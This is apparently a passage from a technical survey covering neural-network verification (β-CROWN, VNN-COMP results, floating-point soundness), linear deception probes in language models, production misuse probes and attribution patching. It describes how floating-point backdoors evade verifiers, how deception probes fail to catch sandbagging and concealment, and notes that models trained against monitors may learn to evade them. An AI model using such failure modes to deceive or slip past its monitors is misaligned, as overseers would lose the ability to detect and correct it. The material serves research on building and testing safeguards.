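With enough time, this procedure answers any such question about a ReLU network. But 30 unstable units can produce about a billion cases, so the procedure is practical only if the relaxation resolves most of them early.

Each case also comes with a condition on the inputs, which β-CROWN uses to tighten the bound. Suppose x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and we need a lower bound on 2x₁ + x₂. The minimum over the whole square is −3, at (−1, −1), but the condition excludes that point. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) never raises the value where the condition holds, so the minimum of 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) over the square is a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the expression reduces to x₁, and the bound improves to −1, which is exact. A poor choice of β loosens the bound but keeps it valid, as with the slopes.

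The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and processes many cases in parallel on graphics processors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describes further additions, including relaxations for sigmoid and trigonometric functions and an exact solver for smaller networks.

### Results from VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and on standardized hardware since 2021. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

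α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. The 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the regular problems. In 2026 there were 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and 6 extended ones. The table shows five of the thirteen tools on the regular benchmarks of 2026. Wrong answers include missing or invalid counterexamples.

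| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits the problem. It found almost as many counterexamples as the winner but proved only about a quarter as many properties. The comparison is somewhat unfair to plain CROWN, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems it could solve. On one such benchmark, which uses CIFAR-100 images, SuperSimple proved no properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

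The 94% depends partly on one large, easy benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 of that benchmark's problems, which all involve networks with about 4,000 parameters. It solved 91% of the remaining problems.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an ImageNet classifier, though some of them allow changes to only a few pixels. It solved 62% of the problems on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each.

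Proofs are harder when every pixel can change by a realistic amount. For another benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make verification easier, then ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. One CIFAR-10 network classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and the verifier proved it robust on 35.5% of the images to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. A wider network classified 85.4% correctly, and the verifier proved it robust on 60.3% to changes of up to 2/255. The verifier ran out of time on another 14.3%, so the wider network is robust on between 60.3% and 74.6% of the images.

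One benchmark tests whether tools can prove a bound on linearization error. It uses a set of linear models to approximate a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Each linear model has a stated margin of error for its own region, and the tools must check whether the network's output stays within that margin. α,β-CROWN and several other tools settled all 60 problems in 2026, proving 59 of the margins and finding a counterexample to the other.

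### Wrong answers

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. A claimed proof is much harder to check, and the organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. They count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

This rule can give full marks to an unsound tool. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. But the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. We can't tell from the scores whether ACT made a real advance or has a bug.

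Some benchmarks have known answers. One encodes logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as networks, and SuperSimple gave all 14 of its wrong answers on it. Another, SoundnessBench, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to supply proofs that independent software can check.

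The 2025 results also show that replacing proofs with samples can lead to more wrong answers. SobolBox declares a property true if the range of outputs it finds by sampling and local search contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 55 wrong answers that year, compared with five from NeuralSAT, two from CORA and none from the other four tools.

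Those counts come from the stricter of two scoring rules. Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, so they also scored the tools with a tolerance of one millionth for counterexamples. This turned 433 accepted proofs into wrong answers, 382 of them from SobolBox and none from α,β-CROWN. Many of the 433 may have been correct proofs of the original property, because the tolerance slightly changes what the tools have to prove. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance no longer counts against another tool's proof.

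### Exact outputs and computed outputs

Rounding can also undermine a correct proof. A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that they enclose the network's output in exact arithmetic. But the deployed network also rounds, so its computed output can fall outside those bounds.

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ again. Suppose a neuron adds the four numbers 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 2:

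| Order of addition | 32-bit result |
|---|---|
| 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ | 2 |
| 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ | 0 |

If the verifier adds in the first order, no step needs rounding, and its lower and upper bounds are both 2. These bounds are correct for exact arithmetic, but a computer that adds in the second order outputs 0. The order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together.

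Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this mismatch by adding neurons of this kind to a classifier of handwritten digits to trigger a hidden change in its answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. All ten verifier setups they tested, including several from the CROWN family, missed this backdoor when the verifier's precision differed from the precision that triggered it.

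Another version relied on the order of addition and used 512 ones instead of two. All ten setups failed to detect it, although it never activated in the eight computing environments that Szász and colleagues tried. An easier version activated in one of those environments, a graphics processor handling one image at a time, and six of the setups failed to detect it.

An attacker has to plant these backdoors, so they matter most when someone verifies a network from an untrusted source. But ordinary networks can also violate their certificates. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) darkened images until a verifier could barely prove the network robust on them. They then found altered versions within the certified distance that the network misclassified because of rounding errors. To mislead CROWN, however, they had to choose the network's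 weights or structure themselves.

### Murray's correction for Lipschitz certificates

Even a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness can issue false certificates if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found examples from one such certifier on three image classifiers. The certified distances involved were far too small to matter in practice in 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter in 16-bit formats.

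The program uses the same theorem as CLEVER, but with a proved Lipschitz constant L. It certifies a distance ε if the gap between the chosen class and each rival is larger than Lε. Murray replaces this with

measured gap − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the gap at the original input, and E₂ limits it at any altered input within ε. Both terms are necessary because the deployed network computes both outputs with rounding. For example, with a gap of 3 and L = 10, the old test accepts ε = 0.299 with 0.01 to spare. If E₁ and E₂ add up to 0.02, the new test rejects it.

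The error terms come from adding up the worst possible rounding at each layer and multiplying it by the most that later layers could amplify it. A separate check rules out numbers too large for the format. The standard rounding bound used for the error terms holds for any order of addition. For the four-number sum above, it allows an error of about 8, which covers the actual discrepancy of 2.

The correction works well at 32 and 64 bits but can become useless at lower precision. The bounds grow very quickly once the number of inputs to a unit, multiplied by the format's relative rounding error, reaches 1. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI hardware, that error is 1/256, so the limit is 256 inputs. Even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The theory also covers only fully connected ReLU networks.

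Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision and order of every operation in the deployed system, and having the verifier use the same order and rounding rules. They don't offer a corrected verifier for linear relaxations.

### Inputs outside the certified ball

A robustness certificate covers every input within a stated distance of one input, and that distance can be tiny. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a robot's camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but we can infer little from them about a robot that drives across a room.

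A verifier can also certify the classifier's answer at an input outside the original ball, and that answer may be wrong. Suppose a classifier chooses class A when 1 − x is positive and class B otherwise. At x = 0 it chooses A, and no change to x smaller than 1 can alter that. If an attacker moves the input to x = 3, the classifier chooses B, and no change smaller than 2 can alter that. If the true class is still A, the wrong answer is certified over a larger radius than the right answer was.

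Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated this with real image classifiers in 2020. They changed images by more than the certified distance, but smoothly enough that the changes were hard to notice, and the altered images received large certificates for wrong labels. The original certificates remained true because they did not cover the altered images. The attack is dangerous for a system that computes a certificate for each new input and treats a large certificate as a sign that nobody has tampered with the input.

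### Properties that leave out correctness

The usual robustness property requires only that the label stay the same throughout the ball. A classifier that labels every image "cat" satisfies it for every image and every distance. Researchers avoid this problem in tests by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly, as in the 35.5% and 60.3% figures above. This requires the correct label, which a deployed system usually doesn't have.

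More specific properties can also fail to rule out some errors. In an object-detection benchmark, the network passes if at least one of its predicted boxes still identifies the object after the image changes. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties, but a network that passes could still report objects that aren't there.

Properties about language are hard to write, as the large benchmark of easy problems shows. One of its networks is a small filter that detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each question in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier checks whether the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Across this task and a similar one about medical questions, α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples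 to the other 662.

A proof over the box doesn't cover a new rewording whose numbers fall outside it. A counterexample inside the box may not matter, because it need not correspond to any sentence.

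## Deception probes: linear detectors inside language models

No verifier can prove that a large language model never deceives its users. Such models have billions of parameters, compared with 138 million for the largest network in VNN-COMP, and nobody has a precise definition of deception for a verifier to check. Researchers instead look for signs of deception in the model's activations, most simply with a linear probe. A probe has no linearization remainder to bound, so its reliability depends on how closely its labelled training examples resemble the data it is later used on.

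### How researchers build a probe

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained one of their probes on pairs of contrasting instructions. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reuse this method and describe its steps. They enter a simple statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, twice as the model's reply. In one copy, the instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a deceptive one. The reply is the same in both copies, so any difference in the activations must come from the instructions.

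The researchers then run both copies through the model and record the activations at one layer for each token (a word or part of a word) of the reply. They leave out the last five tokens because by then it is usually clear whether the statement is true or false, and the probe might detect that instead of the intent to deceive.

Next, they use logistic regression to choose the weights w and the constant b. This method turns the score s = w·a + b into an estimated probability of deception,

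p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

and looks for the w and b that minimize the sum of −ln p over the deceptive examples and −ln(1 − p) over the honest ones. A penalty on large weights discourages the fit from relying on quirks of a few examples.

Suppose there are only two activations, with w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. A token with activations (2, 1) scores 1.5, a probability of 82%. A token with activations (0, 1) scores −1.5, or 18%. To score a whole reply, the researchers average the scores of its tokens, which gives 0 here, or 50%. Because the probe is linear, averaging the activations first and scoring the average, (1, 1), gives the same result.

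The last step is to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary chats and set the threshold so that only 1% of them score higher. This step requires no deceptive examples.

### The results on Llama-3.3-70B

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. Besides the instruction pairs, they used a second training set of simple roleplaying scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging).

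The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on chats unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that probes were promising for future monitoring but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

If deception is rare, most of the probe's alarms could be false. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive and the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses. With a 1% false positive rate, it would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones out of 100,000, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct. The 1% rate applies only to ordinary chats, and the probe might flag honest answers more often in tense scenarios where a lie would be tempting.

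### What high accuracy establishes

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a weighted sum of activations can separate the two labels on data like the training data. High accuracy on the training examples is much weaker evidence. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, and with fewer training examples than that, some weighted sum will almost always separate the two labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

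Held-out accuracy doesn't establish that the probe's direction represents deception. Suppose a training set contains two signals. One tracks deception and equals 1 in deceptive examples and −1 in honest ones. The other tracks style, perhaps a theatrical tone, and equals 3 and −3 in the same examples. Many choices of weights would separate these examples equally well. The penalty on large weights favours weights in the ratio 1 to 3, such as 0.1 and 0.3, because they reach a given score with the smallest total size. Deceptive examples then score 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and nine tenths of that comes from style.

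| Example | Deception signal | Style signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, theatrical (training) | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Honest, plain (training) | −1 | −3 | −1.0 |
| Deceptive, plain (new) | 1 | −3 | −0.8 |
| Honest, theatrical (new) | −1 | 3 | 0.8 |

The probe separates honest from deceptive answers perfectly on the training data and on any held-out examples from the same source. On the new examples, it gives every honest answer a higher deception score than every deceptive one, so its AUROC is 0. Only the link between deception and style has changed; the activations remain within their earlier range, and the deception signal is as clear as before.

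### Moving probes to new kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues found a milder version of this reversal in Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the probe with its original instructions and tested it on ten sets of 54 to 1,136 responses. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 across the sets but was 0.374 on the "known facts" part of MASK, a benchmark that records a model's answer to a neutral question and then pressures the model to contradict it. That part has only about 200 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce a figure so far below 0.5.

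The activations did contain a usable signal, but the original probe was using a different direction. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on 80% of each test set and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets.

One scenario suggests why truthful answers can score higher than lies. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about software faults in the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with instructions to state the opposite of the truth did not. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the original probe reacts to answers that depart from the role, which in this case calls for lying.

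In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of factual statements only 2.5%. The same comparison on Llama-3.3-70B gave almost the same figure for instructions, 71.0%.

They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The best single probe, which they chose using a small validation sample, raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised it to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results. Part of this gain seems to be real, because when they split each test set in half, the probe that did best on one half came first on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. Even so, the best probe for the known-facts set reached only 0.697.

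Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception worries them most and train a probe for it. This is sensible for a known threat, but it gives little protection against kinds of deception the developer hasn't thought of.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split between two test sets. Its five probes were trained on pairs with identical answers and different instructions. Three reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs, and four scored above 0.95 on a new set built in the same way. But on roleplaying scenarios, where the deception is in the answer itself, the best score was 0.706. The probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored 0.964 on roleplaying with Llama-3.3-70B, and the paper suggests that the larger model may explain the difference.

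A forum study tested transfer in every direction among three of the datasets from the original work (roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging, with 171 to 932 dialogues each), using five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out dialogues from the training dataset, but only 0.468 over the 30 transfers to a different dataset. When probes trained on roleplaying were tested on sandbagging, they usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. But the small models were processing text that the 70B model had written, so these results don't show how well a probe would detect the small models' own deception.

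### Harmful requests and surface patterns

Researchers also use probes to detect harmful requests, which are easier to collect and label than deceptive answers. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set combined up to 500 harmless instructions from one collection with up to 500 harmful requests from another. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same collections.

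On two other collections of harmful requests, the probes classified between 0% and 43% as harmful. Larger models didn't help. With the same training data, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 42% of the requests in one collection, while the probe on the 70B version detected 17%.

Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned. They began with a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was between 84% and 100% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%, so wording alone was nearly enough to tell deceptive text from honest text.

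They then used GPT-4o to make the harmful requests harmless while keeping the sentence structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o rephrased them, accuracy rose to 83% to 100% in the cases tested. The probes were evidently responding to how requests were phrased. They also responded to individual words, giving false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

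When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether a request was harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on all four collections they tried. The probes therefore failed to extract information that these models could use.

However, these training sets were unusually narrow, so a probe could do well on them just by learning which collection a request came from. The experiments are strong evidence that near-perfect accuracy on such data means little, but they are weaker evidence about probes trained on a wide mix of requests.

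### Is linearity to blame?

A linear probe cannot detect some patterns. Suppose a model's answer is deceptive when two activations have the same sign, as at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and honest when they have opposite signs, as at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two activations separates the deceptive points from the honest ones, but the product of the activations does.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add such products to the probe. With one weight for every pair of activations, a model with 5,000 activations per layer would need 25 million extra weights. They avoid this by using powers of a small number of weighted sums:

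score = b + w·a + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·a)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to the highest degree and r from 1 to 64, and training sets the numbers λ and the weights u. Each extra degree adds about 320,000 weights. The first two terms are an ordinary linear probe, so the software can calculate the higher terms only when the linear result is unclear.

Oldfield and colleagues trained degree-five probes to detect harmful requests in WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most harmful requests and most of the requests it flags are harmful. The validation examples are a random part of the training data, and the test set is separate.

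| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Degree five, validation | Degree five, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 97.6 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 86.7 | 98.1 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 97.2 | 84.5 |

The extra terms raised the test score by less than 1.4 points on every model, though the gain was larger for some categories of harm. Both kinds of probe lost about 10 to 13 points between the validation and test data, so the change of data mattered far more than the shape of the boundary. The same was true in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where a small neural network did about as badly as logistic regression on the harmless rewrites.

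Training can also fail to find a good linear direction that exists. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on the roleplaying dataset using Llama-3.1-8B. The AUROC on three other datasets was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then broke the activations down into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and kept the first 100.

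A probe trained only on roleplaying did much better with 8 to 15 well-chosen components. Its score rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the reports that hid insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. This shows that weights learned from roleplaying can work on other kinds of deception if the probe excludes the misleading directions. But Yoo and Skapars chose the components using labelled examples from the new datasets, which a developer facing an unknown kind of deception wouldn't have.

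They also tried choosing components without those labels. They had a language model rate, from the training examples at each end of every component, how likely the contrast was to carry over to other settings. Using the 19 top-rated components raised the AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading but only to 0.662 on sandbagging. All these results come from one layer of one model.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also points to narrow training data. On Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on more styles brought the average back to between 0.979 and 0.983, even on styles that were not in the training set. A single direction captured only part of the signal, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes using five or more dimensions recovered it. But training on varied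 styles doesn't necessarily help probes detect a new kind of deception, and the probes in this study also transferred poorly between domains.

Full language models can fail in the same way. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings that lead models to lie, including pressure to deny facts, sandbagging, and agreement with a user's mistaken opinion. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, adjusting the models' own weights, to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half the types of lie, using about 5,000 examples per run, and tested on the other half.

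Fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On new types, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors transferred best between similar settings. One trained on false claims of being unable to draw ASCII art also detected deliberately bad chess moves. Both are examples of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which detectors trained on other types of lie almost never caught.

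A fine-tuned language model is not limited to a weighted sum of activations, so linearity can't explain this failure. Narrow training data is a better explanation, but adding more types of data may not be enough, since performance on new types of lie didn't improve when Hopkins and colleagues combined several datasets. The labels may be part of the problem, because about a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and some of the "lies" may have been confusion or role-play. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no fine-tuning, which suggests that the lies were detectable from the transcripts.

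### Probes in production

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both use probes to detect misuse. Misuse is easier to detect than deception in one respect, because experts can usually tell from the text whether a request is harmful. Probes are attractive because the model has already computed the activations, so checking them takes almost no extra compute.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each threshold by minimizing a weighted average of error rates on validation data. False alarms on ordinary requests had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Ordinary requests are so much more common than attacks that even a small false-alarm rate would affect many users.

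They then tested the probes on several kinds of data that differed from the training data. The table compares three of the probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job.

| Error | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
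| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten by a language model | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because it averages over all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 5 each and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The attention probe runs the activations through a small neural network and calculates a separate weight for each token, but the many other tokens still outweighed the harmful ones. The selected probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

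Taking the highest score risks false alarms on long harmless prompts, since any one of their many passages could score high. Kramár and colleagues tested this by scoring each prompt with the maximum of a linear probe's running average. This method missed only 1.7% of the long attacks, but it flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for plain averaging and 1.2% for the selected probe.

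Kramár and colleagues also fixed the problem by training an attention probe on long prompts, but this made training 22 times more expensive. Another option is to let the probe decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower estimated error than either detector alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. These findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

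*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe as a first filter to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so the first threshold can be low. Training averages scores over a sliding window of tokens to keep one odd token from triggering an alarm.

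In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. It needed about one fortieth of the computing power of a single large classifier that reads every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a method that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. That is good evidence for the whole system, but it doesn't establish how well the linear probe would work alone. The 0.05% figure also doesn't measure how many attacks the system misses.

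### Guaranteed error rates and shifts in the data

A developer can prove a limit on a probe's false alarms without knowing what its direction represents. The developer takes n honest chats that played no part in the training and sets the threshold at the kth highest score among them. If a new honest chat comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 chats. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most

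k/(n + 1)

With 999 chats and k = 10, this is 1%. The proof holds for any detector, linear or not, including a useless one.

The 1% is an average over all the sets of 999 chats the developer might have drawn, so the threshold from any one set may flag somewhat more than 1% of honest chats. The developer can check its threshold on a fresh sample. If the probe flags 100 out of 10,000 honest chats, the true rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence.

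Bounding a probe's miss rate is harder because deceptive examples are scarce. One of Natarajan and colleagues' test sets contains only 27 deceptive answers. A probe that misses 10% of such answers would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 27, since 0.9²⁷ ≈ 0.06. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 deceptive examples with no misses. The examples also have to be independent, so 300 variations on one scenario would not be enough.

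All these guarantees depend on new data coming from the same source as the test data. If the source changes, a new chat is no longer equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and the proof fails. Suppose 10% of honest chats are of a kind absent from the test data. In the worst case, the probe flags all of them, and the limit on false alarms rises from 1% to 0.9 × 1% + 10% = 10.9%. To calculate this weaker limit, the developer must still know what share of honest chats is of the new kind.

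Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, measured how much a probe's false alarm rate can change when its training data comes from a different source. They used linear probes to detect lies in DolusChat, a dataset of paired truthful and deceptive answers, and set each probe's threshold so that it caught 90% of the lies. Probes trained on DolusChat itself had false alarm rates of 0.3% for Llama 70B and 1.9% for Qwen 32B. When the probes were trained on two other datasets, the rates rose to between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen.

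A developer can often restore the limit on false alarms by using recent honest chats to reset the threshold. But if honest answers now score higher, the threshold must rise too, and the probe will catch fewer lies. If the probe ranks most honest answers above deceptive ones, as the original probe did on MASK, no threshold will make it useful. The developer would discover this problem only by testing the probe on labelled lies of the new kind.

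Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection without giving up the behavior. For deception in real use, the main obstacle is that researchers can't draw a representative sample of the lies a future model might tell for reasons of its own. They can get models to lie with instructions, roles and pressure, and measure how many of those lies a probe catches, but that catch rate isn't guaranteed to hold for the lies they can't sample.

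## Attribution patching: predicting edits to a language model from gradients

Researchers fit deception probes to labelled data, but they also linearize language models in the strict sense, by differentiating them, usually to find out which parts of a model cause a behavior. Attribution patching uses a single set of gradients to estimate the effect of changing each part in turn. The changes are often large, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on how accurate the linearization is far from the point where the gradients were computed.

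### Activation patching and its linear shortcut

Suppose a researcher wants to know which components of a model lead it to answer "Spain" when asked which country Barcelona is in. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on this prompt and on a matching one about Beijing, and records the activations. The researcher then repeats the Barcelona run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing run, and measures how much the score for "Spain" changes. The result is exact for that replacement, but each component needs its own run.

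Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) show in *AtP\** how much computation this can take. They treat each neuron at each token as a separate component, so the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion components to test on a 1,024-token prompt.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, replaces these runs with a linear estimate. Let M(a) be the score as a function of one component's activation a, and let a′ be the replacement value. Then

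true effect = M(a′) − M(a)

estimate = ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

A backward pass computes the gradient ∇M for every component at once, so two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for each one. The operating point is the Barcelona run, and the remainder is the true effect minus the estimate.

Researchers often check the components with the largest estimates by patching them directly. This catches false positives, but it misses components whose estimates are wrongly close to zero, because those are never patched.

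### Saturation

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns a probe's score into a probability, is almost flat at both ends. At z = 8 its value is 0.9997 and its slope is 0.0003. If a patch lowers z by 10, to −2, the output falls by 0.88. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.003, about 260 times too small.

Linearizing at the other end, z = −2, works much better here. The slope there is 0.105, which predicts a change of 1.05 over the same distance. But if the patch moves the input from 8 to −8, the function is nearly flat at both ends, so linearizing at either one predicts a change close to zero, even though the output changes by almost 1.

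Attention heads contain functions of this kind. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the weight on its token is a sigmoid function of that key's score. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the gradient with respect to that token's key is close to zero, even if the patch would move the head's attention elsewhere.

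The same problem arises for tokens that the head ignores. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has risen by about ln(1/α). For a weight of 0.001, this rise is 6.9 and brings the weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.007.

As with masked gradients in image classifiers, a researcher can't tell from the small gradient alone whether the function is flat everywhere or only nearby.

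### Effects that cancel

A component can affect the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose its direct effect is +1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the linearization gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

### AtP\* and its bound on missed components

AtP\* is Kramár and colleagues' version of attribution patching, with a correction for each problem. The first correction, for queries and keys, recomputes the attention weights exactly from the patched value and linearizes only what comes after them. In the sigmoid example, it would use the true change of −0.88. Applying it to all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

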